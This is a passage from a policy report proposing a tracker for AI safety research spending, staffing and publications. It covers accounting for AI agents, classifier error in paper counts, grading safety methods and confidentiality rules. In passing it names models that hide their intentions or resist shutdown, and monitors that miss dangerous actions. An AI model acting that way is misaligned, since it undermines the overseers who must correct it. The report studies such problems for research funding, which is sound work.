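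AI agents create another gap, because their work isn't recorded on any payroll. For example, AI agents worked on safety research in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. G-FINDER's form would capture the time of the people who set up and supervised such a study, but it would capture the agents' work only if the company listed the cost of running them as a direct cost.

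Here is a made-up company that replaces some of its safety researchers with agents:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers (FTE) | 20 | 12 |
| Staff cost | $10 million | $6 million |
| Compute for experiments | $5 million | $5 million |
| Agents, at the company's cost | $0 | $1 million |
| Agents, at the price customers pay | $0 | $6 million |

If the form ignores the agents, spending falls by 27%, from $15 million to $11 million. Counting them at the company's own cost gives a fall of 20%, and counting them at the price customers pay gives a rise of 13%. None of these figures shows whether the company did more safety research, because that depends on how good the agents' work was.

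Converting the agents' work into full-time equivalents would require somebody to judge how long a person would have taken to do it. If an agent finished in an hour what would have taken a person a week, the company could report a week of work, so it would have an incentive to choose a high number. Agents can also produce thousands of failed attempts that no human researcher would have made.

It is better to keep staff, compute and model use separate on the form:

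| Item | What the company reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time equivalents and what they cost | People who only run the company's general systems |
| Compute | Chip-hours used in safety experiments, by type of chip | Chips that run the research agents |
| Model use | Which models the agents used, and how much text they processed | Ordinary customer use |
| Other direct costs | Purchases for a particular project, such as outside data or testers | General overheads |
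| Grants to outsiders | Cash paid, with donated compute listed separately | Promises |

The rule about agents' chips prevents another kind of double counting. Running a model uses compute, so a company could report the same chips under both compute and model use. When agents run experiments, the chips that run the agents themselves belong under model use, and the chips that train or test other models belong under compute.

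Keeping the items separate would also make the first years of data easier to interpret. If a company's staff numbers fell while its model use rose sharply, it might be automating its safety research. If all the items fell, it would probably be doing less of it. A single dollar total could hide either change, especially if the price of using AI models was also falling.

The form is also useful for non-profit laboratories. Mercor, which supplies AI training data, has promised $5 million for safety research, which will pay for model use and experts' time as well as researchers' hours. If a laboratory received this help as services, its cash accounts would understate the cost of its work.

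Companies may refuse to reveal their chip-hours, since rivals could use the figures to learn how much compute each company has. The tracker could publish only combined totals, as G-FINDER does, but there are so few large developers that a combined total would do little to hide each company's figure.

### What to divide the spending by

A figure such as $350 million is hard to interpret alone, so people compare it with something larger. The obvious choice is AI companies' spending on data centres, because it is widely reported. That comparison makes safety research look tiny, but it doesn't show whether companies neglect the research.

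Companies use data centres mostly for work other than research, such as serving customers. Data centres also last for years, while a research budget covers one year. Suppose a company spends 200 on research, including 10 on safety research, and 1,000 on building data centres. The next year it doubles its data-centre spending to serve new customers and leaves its research spending unchanged. Safety spending falls from 1% to 0.5% of data-centre spending but stays at 5% of research spending.

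Dividing philanthropic grants by data-centre spending is even worse, because it leaves out the companies' own safety research. The ratio would stay the same if every developer doubled its safety team.

The number of research staff is a more useful denominator. If 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, the share is 5%, and the company could raise it by hiring more safety researchers or moving existing staff to safety work. Counting people also avoids some of the distortion caused by rising pay. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries, because developers compete for the same people and can pay some of them millions of dollars a year. If salaries double, a doubled budget employs the same number of researchers, and adjusting the budget for consumer prices would not show this.

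The share of staff working on safety will become less informative as AI agents do more of the work. It also depends on job titles, so a company could raise it by renaming its product reliability team a safety team. The tracker would have to use its own scope to count both the safety researchers and the total.

The safety share of research compute measures how much of a company's computing power for research goes to those researchers. The total should cover all chip-hours used for research, including training new models, but not those used to serve customers. OpenAI's promise would have been much easier to check if it had been stated as the chip-hours the safety team used in a year divided by the company's research total for that year.

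One huge training run can halve the safety share of compute even if the safety team keeps the same number of chips. A low share may also reflect the kind of safety research a company does, since theoretical work needs almost no compute. It is therefore best to read the share of compute alongside the share of staff. If a company has 10% of its researchers but 1% of its research compute in safety, it may be giving them too little compute, or it may employ a lot of theorists. Asking the researchers whether their compute requests were turned down would help to distinguish the two.

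There is no agreement on what share of its resources a developer should devote to safety. If one developer devoted 3% of its research compute to safety and another 12%, people could reasonably ask the first to explain the difference, but both shares might be too small. The 12% might also consist entirely of work that improves the second developer's products.

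## Counting and grading AI safety research output

Anyone can count published papers without asking companies for their financial records. But existing counts disagree widely, and even an accurate count would not show which safety problems remain unsolved.

### What the existing counts cover

ETO has the largest count. It finds English-language AI safety research with a classifier, a program that sorts articles by features such as the words in their titles and abstracts. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Safety output grew by 315% over that period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, which was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was also growing.

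The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research in the same years. These figures suggest that safety's share of AI research is now nearer 3%, though rounding makes the estimate rough.

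The editions do not form a consistent series. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the third. In the second edition, 30% of 45,000 articles is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but the third edition has fewer for 2019 to 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. At least part of the fall must therefore come from changes in the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO had removed Web of Science, a large commercial source, from its database. ETO also revised its records of where authors work.

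The 2026 classification of conference papers covers every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. A large language model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

Most of that growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, but a tracker that collected papers only from well-known safety groups would still miss most of the field.

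Strauss and colleagues found the highest share, with 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers (12.5%) on safety and reliability. They included only papers with an author at one of five companies or six American universities. However, their totals for the two groups add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 fewer than the overall total. They may have counted the safety papers twice in the overall total, in which case the share is 14.3%.

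| Count | Research covered | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| ETO, second edition | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Conference classification | Papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020 – March 2025 | 12.5% |

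### Why the shares differ

Most of the difference between safety's 8.3% share of conference papers and its 2% share of AI research in general arises because the two figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up only about 0.9% of those the conferences accepted, less than half of ETO's share for almost the same period. The conference classification puts fairness and general reliability in separate classes, whereas ETO counts both as safety.

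The choice of venue affects the denominator. ETO divides by all AI research, including the large medical literature, where few authors would have a reason to study AI safety. Strauss and colleagues divide by generative AI papers from institutions that do a lot of safety research, and they define safety research broadly. The narrower denominator and the broad definition both raise their share.

The rule for crediting papers affects how institutions compare. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the conference safety papers but led only 42 of them. Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of four authors gets half the credit.

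Counting citations instead of papers makes a company's total sensitive to a single missing record. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI's generative AI research with 17,709 citations, but their data lacks the citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by more than two-thirds.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify publications as safety or non-safety by their titles, covering 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind, though much of Google DeepMind's work was about applications and new capabilities. The share was clearly falling at Anthropic, and Finke suggested that someone judging only by recent output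 might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The data are too weak to support this surprising result. In the comments on Finke's study, a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate website, which the study did not cover. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its share. Finke also thought that Anthropic's safety research might have kept its share while the product teams published more.

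### How a good classifier can nearly double the count

Even a classifier with low error rates can produce a misleading total when safety papers are rare. In this made-up example, 500 of 10,000 papers are about safety. The classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
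| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier gives a share of 9.25% instead of 5%, and fewer than half of the papers it flags are about safety. It also understates growth. If the number of safety papers doubled to 1,000, the classifier would flag 900 of them and 450 other papers, so the measured share would rise from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of only 46% when the true share had doubled.

Checking a sample by hand can correct the total. If someone reads 200 of the 925 flagged papers and finds that 97 are about safety, the estimate for all the flagged papers is 97 ÷ 200 × 925, or about 450. With a sample of that size, chance alone could easily move the estimate between about 385 and 515.

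The checker also has to sample the papers that the classifier did not flag, which is harder because missed papers are so rare. A sample of 400 would contain about two. Finding none would suggest that the classifier had missed nothing, and finding five would suggest that it had missed 113. Both results are plausible when the true number is 50. Reading extra papers that the classifier nearly flagged is more efficient, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

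ETO did the most thorough check. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its article database, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand. In the part they kept for testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and the classifier flagged 79.8% of the safety articles. If those rates held for the whole database, the true number of safety articles would be about 41,000, compared with the 45,000 flagged.

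ETO's published test scores probably do not hold for AI research as a whole. Judging by those scores, about 31% of the test articles were about safety, compared with about 2% of all AI research, and false alarms usually make up more of the flagged articles when the topic is rarer. But the test articles were probably harder to sort. The classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the test articles that were not about safety, and at that rate it would have flagged more than 13% of all AI research, but it flagged only about 2%. We cannot tell from the test how many of the 45,000 flagged articles are about safety, and someone would have to read a fresh sample of them to find out.

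People also disagree about what to count. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original label for 75% of them. Two people who each picked 31% of articles at random would agree on 57%, so 75% is only modest agreement. A classifier trained on such labels learns any preferences the labellers had.

The compilers of the conference data gave no error rate, but they published the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check it. In 2019 the model flagged nine of 2,701 papers as safety research, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.3% that year. If false positives stayed that rare, most of the later growth is real. But they may have become more common, because "alignment" is now a common word for ordinary product training, and the compilers put 457 of the 2,328 safety papers under alignment training.

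Delaney and colleagues sorted company papers by hand and used a language model to check the categories. Even so, a bug in their code excluded some relevant papers from the first version. Reading the papers in a collection doesn't reveal the ones the search missed.

Improving a classifier can also create a false trend. The developer of *The Guardrail*, a website that finds and sorts new safety papers, acknowledges both false positives and false negatives and keeps adjusting the model's instructions. That is sensible for a reading list, but a tracker that changes its instructions also has to apply the new ones to old papers.

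### Where there is little research

Sorting papers by topic is more useful to a funder than a total, because research can grow quickly while some problems receive almost no attention. Delaney and colleagues did this for their 80 company papers. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, reviewed each paper's title and abstract, and put it in the one category that fitted best. The conference data gives a later and wider comparison, though the categories match only roughly:

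| Topic | Company papers, 2022 – July 2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and related training | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness and attacks | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |
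| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design, which means building systems with properties that researchers can prove or otherwise guarantee. They did not include control, which is research on preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to, although companies had published nothing specifically on it. Their prediction takes account of incentives as well as publication counts, so it is more useful to a funder than the zeros in the table.

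The low number of conference papers on control and model organisms does not prove that these topics are neglected. Much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, and a new topic may take years to reach conferences. A topic may also need only a few papers, since one careful experiment that shows how a model hides its intentions could be worth more than 50 small improvements to a defence.

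Strauss and colleagues looked for a different gap, in research on what happens after companies release their models. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as "clinician", "financial" and "addictive". After they adjusted for shared authorship, only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with effects on users' behaviour, such as persuasion, and none covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

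Only 26% of the matching medical papers and 18% of the matching finance papers were about safety or reliability, so the 4% and 6% figures overstate the attention to safety in these areas. A keyword search can also miss papers, such as one on emotional dependence that never uses "addictive" or any other word on the list.

The yearly "Shallow review of technical AI safety" sorts research by approach. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research processed a year of preprints, forum posts and social media, spent about two hours on each entry and collected about 800 links. It left out security, misuse and policy. The review gives newcomers a good overview of the field, but two hours is not long enough to judge whether a method works. A reader whose organisation is listed reported that the links to its three publications were correct but the titles seemed invented, probably by a language model. A tracker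 can use a language model to gather entries, but a person should open every link.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing models' general capabilities and 13 on their ability to act independently, but only six on whether they have dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical or similar weapons. Some of that last group of research may be secret for good reason, so a small count there is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be for, say, safety among several AI systems.

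### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The author looked at each organisation's staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made a self-described intuitive guess.

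The technical total includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at large developers, work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting current models until their outputs are acceptable. That is nearly the total for the whole technical field in the other estimate, because Arb Research includes teams that do this work as part of building products.

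The growth rates are even less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 21% a year for technical staff, but its model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since its first year. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This overstates past staff numbers and understates growth. Comparing the estimates of 300 and 600 gives 26% a year, but the author had also added more organisations to the list, which overstates growth.

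Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argue that almost nobody works on alignment itself, and that much of the field does indirect work such as risk assessments, capability tests and policy. They accept that making current models behave well might help with more ambitious alignment. Whether the 500 people in "iterative alignment" count as working on alignment itself therefore depends on whether their methods will still work on much more capable systems.

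For neglected approaches, a rough headcount may be enough. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between two and 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. That range is wide, but even 20 is far fewer than 500.

### A WHO-style review for AI safety

A tracker modelled on WHO's reviews would start with a list of unsolved problems and then record which methods might solve each one and how good the evidence is. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) could serve as a first draft of that list. It links 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction.

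Those numbers alone do not show that resistance to shutdown is neglected, because the 24 agendas may be small or nearly identical. The list also comes from one school of thought, as its title indicates. Someone who cares more about chatbots' effects on users would write a different one. The people running the tracker should ask experts with different views to agree on a list, and separately publish the problems the experts could not agree on.

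Every method would then get a stage for each problem it is supposed to solve:

| Stage | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Idea | A public proposal that is specific enough to test |
| Result on a small model | An experiment that compares the method with doing nothing or with an existing method |
| Result on a frontier model | A similar result on one of the most capable models of the time, with its name and the date |
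| Independent replication | A similar result from a team with no shared staff or financial interest |
| Use in deployment | A developer's documentation that a released system uses the method, with data on how well it works |

Regulators require drug developers to go through the stages of development roughly in order, but an AI company can release a product that uses a new safety method before anyone outside the company has tested the method. The tracker should therefore record the evidence for every stage and show where it is missing. A method that developers have deployed but nobody has replicated is a good candidate for the next study.

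A result on the best model of 2024 is no longer a frontier result two years later. Recording the model's name and the date lets users see which methods need retesting.

Novelty needs a separate grade, because ten methods that all fail on the same cases give little more protection than one. The main criterion would be that a new method has no known failures in common with existing ones, much as WHO looks for antibiotics with no known cross-resistance. Suppose an existing monitor misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions, and a new monitor also misses 100. If they miss the same 100, adding the new one catches nothing more. If they share only ten misses, the two together miss ten. To apply the criterion, researchers would run each new method on the known failures of existing ones and report how many it catches.

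For many methods nobody has run such a test, so the tracker would also record three indirect signs:

- **New source of evidence:** the method uses information that existing methods ignore, such as activity inside the model instead of its answers.
- **New point of action:** it works at a different time, for example when developers choose the training data instead of when people use the model.
- **New assumption:** it can succeed even if something that existing methods take for granted is false.

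Assumptions are the easiest of these to overlook. In inoculation prompting, researchers deliberately ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training to keep it from becoming more likely to misbehave in general. Although this is an unusual way to act on a model, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) gives it the same assumptions as iterative alignment as a whole, including that models find it hard to deceive people without practice. If that assumption is wrong, inoculation prompting and many better-known methods could fail together.

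### Grading one method

The grade for training on AI feedback, for example, depends on the problem it is judged against. A model rates the answers instead of people, who can't reliably judge work they don't understand. In one version, Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model compares answers with a written list of principles.

The table grades AI feedback against two problems, using the evidence that Delaney and colleagues describe:

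| | Avoiding offensive answers | Supervising work that people cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest stage | Use in deployment | Experiments that imitate the problem |
| Independent replication | Not clear from related studies | No |
| New source of evidence | Yes, a model's judgement | Yes, a model's judgement |
| No known shared failure | Unclear | Unclear, with reason for concern |

Delaney and colleagues consider AI feedback reasonably effective at preventing offensive answers from chatbots. Other researchers have also used one language model to evaluate another, but with different methods and aims, so a strict reviewer wouldn't call their studies replications.

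Nobody can yet directly test how well people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate the problem by having a much weaker model supervise a stronger one. A failure in these tests would be a useful warning, but a success might not carry over to people supervising a system that can detect that it is more capable than they are.

It is also uncertain whether AI feedback would fail on the same cases as human feedback. A model may notice a mistake that a person would miss, but it may share the blind spots of the model it is rating. The Shallow Review lists a paper by Goel and colleagues arguing that similarity between models undermines this kind of supervision. A fair grade is therefore "deployed" for the first problem and "early evidence, shared failure possible" for the second. Someone who recorded only the method's furthest stage would mark it as deployed, which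 might make the second problem look close to solved.

### Unpublished work, AI-written papers and the missing finish line

Companies do not publish all their research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. ETO's *Documentation* for its research almanac warns that nobody knows how much commercial and military work stays hidden, or how including it would change the figures.

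Secrecy can make safety's share of a company's research look too high or too low. Suppose a company does 20 safety projects and 80 projects to make its models more capable. It publishes 15 of the safety projects but withholds all but 15 of the others to avoid helping competitors. Safety then accounts for 50% of its published projects, but only 20% of all its projects. The number of safety papers would still be a valid minimum for the company's safety research. A tracker should therefore report the number of papers from each company and avoid ranking companies by safety's share.

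Papers written by AI cause a different problem. Counting papers is a reasonable rough measure of work if each one takes similar effort, which stops being true when an AI agent can write one in a day. Conferences offer only limited protection. The three in the 2026 classification have accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions, and if submissions doubled at the same acceptance rate, the number of accepted papers would double too.

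The tracker could ask authors how much of the research and writing AI agents did, but some would not answer honestly. Counting changes in the evidence would be more reliable. Whether people or AI agents wrote the papers, one good replication would move a method to a later stage, but five hundred papers repeating a known result on a small model would not. Replications would have to meet further conditions to count as independent, because two teams that rely on the same AI model to design and run their experiments may repeat its mistakes.

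The last difficulty is that the chain does not end with an approval. Use in a product shows only that a developer chose the method, and the method may stop working when the developer releases its next model or when attackers find a way round it. Methods in the tracker should therefore be able to move back to an earlier stage for a particular problem, with the date and evidence recorded for each change.

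The tracker also needs a rule for removing abandoned methods. AI safety methods aren't approved or formally withdrawn as drugs are, so without such a rule the list would grow every year even if most of its entries had been abandoned, and readers could mistake that growth for progress. The tracker could mark a method as inactive after two consecutive editions with no new work on it, and restore it if someone takes it up again. Methods in wide use would need a different rule, since researchers may stop publishing on them because developers have adopted them.

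## Running an AI safety tracker and what it could reveal

An AI safety tracker would need information that companies have no duty to give. Its host and funder matter mainly because they affect whether companies answer and whether readers believe the results.

### Who should host it

G-FINDER has always belonged to a research institute outside government. An institute can choose its own methods, promise companies confidentiality, and win official support while staying independent. For example, according to Policy Cures, a WHO strategy recommended that member states commit to giving G-FINDER their data. But an institute can't force anyone to answer, and it may close if its main funder loses interest.

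A university has similar independence, and Georgetown already hosts ETO's counts of AI safety papers. But academics build careers on new findings, so they have little career incentive to repeat the same survey for ten years. Many also hope for grants or jobs from the companies they would be asking for data.

A government body could require answers if a law allowed it. But companies would worry that regulators might use the figures against them, or that journalists might obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. When Illinois passed an AI safety law in 2026, it had to exempt incident reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from such requests. Chinese developers would also be unlikely to send details of their staff and chips to an American agency.

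An international organisation has the best chance of getting answers from both countries. But governments would first have to agree on what it should count, which could take years.

An independent institute is probably the best place to start, because it could begin with public grant records and seek international backing later. It should not also campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers, includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban may think that answering the Future of Life Institute's survey helps a political opponent.

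### Who pays, how often it publishes and who settles disputes

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, would be the obvious sponsor, but it would also be one of the tracker's main subjects, as the Gates Foundation is in G-FINDER. It might welcome a finding that AI safety needs more money, but not a table showing that its grants duplicate each other. Funding from AI developers would be worse, because they would be paying for a comparison of themselves with their rivals.

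Several funders should share the cost, pay for several years in advance and see the results only when everyone else does. A government tracker could instead charge developers a compulsory fee. Illinois will charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering its law, according to the Daily Herald.

The tracker could add public grants every month and update its grades of the evidence twice a year. Company forms take more work, so collecting them once a year is realistic, but the results should come out within about four months. A delay like G-FINDER's, which is roughly a year, would leave AI figures badly out of date. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year and took only about a month to publish after its evidence cut-off in June 2026, but it relies mainly on public documents.

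A small panel with varied views should settle disputes over scope and publish its reasons. Company staff could argue their case but not vote, and members would sit out decisions about their own employers or funders. The panel should change the rules at most once a year and apply each change to old data too. The seven reviewers for the institute's index can weight the indicators as they see fit. That may suit grading, but a tracker with such loose rules would count the same project one year and leave it out the next.

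### Would companies answer?

A developer might report its safety spending to attract researchers, reassure customers or persuade legislators that a new law is unnecessary. It might also want to know how it compares with its rivals. But the figures could reveal how many chips it has, and a low spending figure could appear in a headline or a lawsuit.

Reporting first is especially unattractive to companies. If one company admits that 3% of its researchers work on safety and its rival says nothing, the criticism will fall on the honest company. The tracker could reduce this problem by collecting figures in confidence and publishing nothing until an agreed number of companies had reported.

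The best evidence of companies' willingness to answer questions comes from the survey for the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine developers in April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and they got at least a little bad publicity for it when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named all four.

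Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the previous edition. The response rate fell from 63% to 56% only because the institute added Mistral to the list. Five of the original eight answered each time, although another company replaced xAI among them.

The five companies that answered also received the five highest overall grades. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, or their answers may have given the reviewers more to praise. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The split was partly luck, since Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87. But a tracker that relied on volunteers would probably get most of its data from the companies that do the most safety work, and so would overstate how much the average company does.

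One of the survey's questions is close to one a tracker would include. Companies were asked for the number of full-time equivalent technical staff on each safety team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Five of nine companies answered the survey, but none gave a staff figure for longer-term research. Only Z.ai gave any number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named their teams without giving their sizes, and Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank.

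OpenAI volunteered that it had budgeted $2 million for outside grants on AI and mental health, but it did not say what its own safety teams cost.

These answers suggest that a tracker shouldn't count on getting useful numbers in its first year. Companies might still fill in a confidential form, since the institute publishes every answer under the company's name.

### What the law requires

None of the main recent laws and agreements appears to require developers to disclose their safety spending. Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in letting outsiders examine what companies do. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

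The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities and protect models from theft. They must also publish a report on each new model and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. None of these provisions requires companies to report how much they spend on safety or how many people work on it. Developers must also file a disclosure statement, but the Daily Herald describes it as a list of contacts and places of business.

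New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and requires large developers to publish safety protocols and file a disclosure statement. Lawyers' summaries of these duties don't mention safety spending. New York doesn't require independent audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

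The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training, mainly for regulators. That figure covers the whole model, so it does not show how much went to safety research. The Act does not seem to require a figure for safety spending, but a tracker's builders should have a lawyer check both the Act and its code of practice.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a commitment to empower an internal oversight team but doesn't mention the team's size or budget. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Those meetings would be a good place to propose a shared form for reporting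 safety staff and compute.

A legal duty may be politically realistic. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A few lines about staff would also be a small addition to an annual audit. But developers might object much more strongly to disclosing figures that reveal their plans than to describing their safety procedures.

### Hiding figures among a few companies

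Publishing only combined totals, as G-FINDER does, would give AI developers little protection if a few of them accounted for nearly all the spending. Here is a made-up example:

| | Safety spending |
|---|---|
| Company A | 90 |
| Company B | 60 |
| Three smaller companies together | 6 |
| Published total | 156 |

Company B can subtract its own 60 from the total and learn that A spends at most 96, which is within 7% of the true figure. Company A can likewise learn that B spends at most 66. If only A and B had reported, each would learn the other's exact figure.

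Statistical offices often test for this danger with the p% rule. It says that a total is safe to publish only if

total − largest figure − second-largest figure ≥ *p*% of the largest figure

With *p* set at 15, the smaller companies in the example would have to spend at least 13.5 between them. They spend 6, so the tracker should not publish the total.

Even if a total hides each company's spending, readers may be able to work out what one company spent by combining it with other published figures. Suppose one new company reports this year. If the tracker publishes this year's overall total and the total for companies that also reported last year, anyone can subtract the second from the first to get the new company's spending. Breaking the total down by topic can also reveal a company's spending, because only one company may work on a neglected topic, and this makes the breakdowns most useful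 to funders among the hardest to publish.

The tracker could publish a range instead. If it reported total spending as "100 to 200", company B would learn only that the other companies together spent between 40 and 140. But readers would not see a rise from 105 to 195, while a rise from 199 to 201 would move the total into the next range and look important.

A trusted auditor could see the exact figures and publish only agreed results, such as whether each company's unrewarded work had grown. The rules in SB 315 are a useful model. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

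Such audits cost money, and outsiders have to take the results on trust. In Illinois each developer also chooses its own auditor. A tracker should choose one auditor for all the companies, because two auditors might treat the same staff or chips differently.

Delayed release is the easiest remedy. The tracker could publish each company's exact figures after two years, when they would reveal less about its current plans. The figures would also be less useful by then, since a company could have dissolved a safety team and moved its chips to other work.

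Publishing ranges now and exact figures later would be sensible. Readers would get an early warning of large changes and could later check the ranges against the exact figures.

### Testing whether useful work crowds out the rest

If the tracker tagged research by commercial usefulness, it could test whether safety work that improves products displaces other safety work. Both need skilled researchers and chips, so a company expanding its product safety team may take them from research that no product needs. In that case, the other work should shrink or stall as commercially useful work grows. But commercially useful work may also support the rest by training researchers and paying for shared tools, in which case both should grow.

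The results might look like this made-up example:

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially useful work | 60 | 240 |
| Commercially unrewarded work | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Unrewarded share | 40% | 20% |

The amount of unrewarded work grew by half, but its share of the field halved because useful work grew faster. Either figure quoted alone would be correct but incomplete. The growth in the amount is evidence against crowding out in its simple form.

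However, the figures don't show that useful work helped unrewarded work. A general boom in AI funding could have raised both, and unrewarded work might have reached 100 if product teams had not been competing for the same staff.

Who paid also matters, because an increase from donors can hide a cut by developers. Suppose developers paid for 30 of the 40 in year 1 and donors paid for 10, while in year 4 developers paid for 15 of the 60 and donors paid for 45. Developers would have halved their unrewarded work even though the total rose. Rising salaries could also hide a fall in the number of researchers. If pay had doubled by year 4, 60 would employ only as many people as 30 did in year 1, a quarter fewer researchers than before.

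Data on researchers' moves between topics would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose 100 people did unrewarded work in year 1. If 40 of them had moved to product safety by year 4 and only ten newcomers had replaced them, product teams would probably be drawing people away. If ten had left and 50 had arrived, many of them from product teams, product safety would look more like a training ground for unrewarded work. The tracker's staff could follow moves through papers and public profiles, but people who join a company and stop publishing would disappear from the data. Staff would have to ask some of them what they work on now and why they moved.

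The tracker could also use new laws to test for crowding out. The main duties in Illinois and New York begin at $500 million in revenue, so it could compare companies just above and just below that line. It would suggest crowding out if the laws made the larger companies do more safety testing and their unrewarded work then fell, while it held steady at the smaller ones. But there may be so few companies near the line that one company's change of strategy would decide the result.

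Existing research hints at crowding out. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' published safety research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and had paid less attention to bias. They suspect commercial incentives caused the shift, but some alignment research has no use in a product either. Companies may also still study bias without publishing the results. Without figures for staff and spending, we cannot tell whether companies moved resources or only changed what they publish.

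### How people could game the figures

If funders and journalists use the tracker, organisations will have a reason to improve their figures without improving their work. The easiest way for a company to do this is to relabel product work as safety research. Suppose a company reports 50 safety researchers one year and 90 the next, while its total research staff stays at 1,000. The tracker's staff should ask which teams the extra 40 people came from and check a sample of their projects against the tracker's scope. Some of the relabelling may be innocent, because research and product teams increasingly work together.

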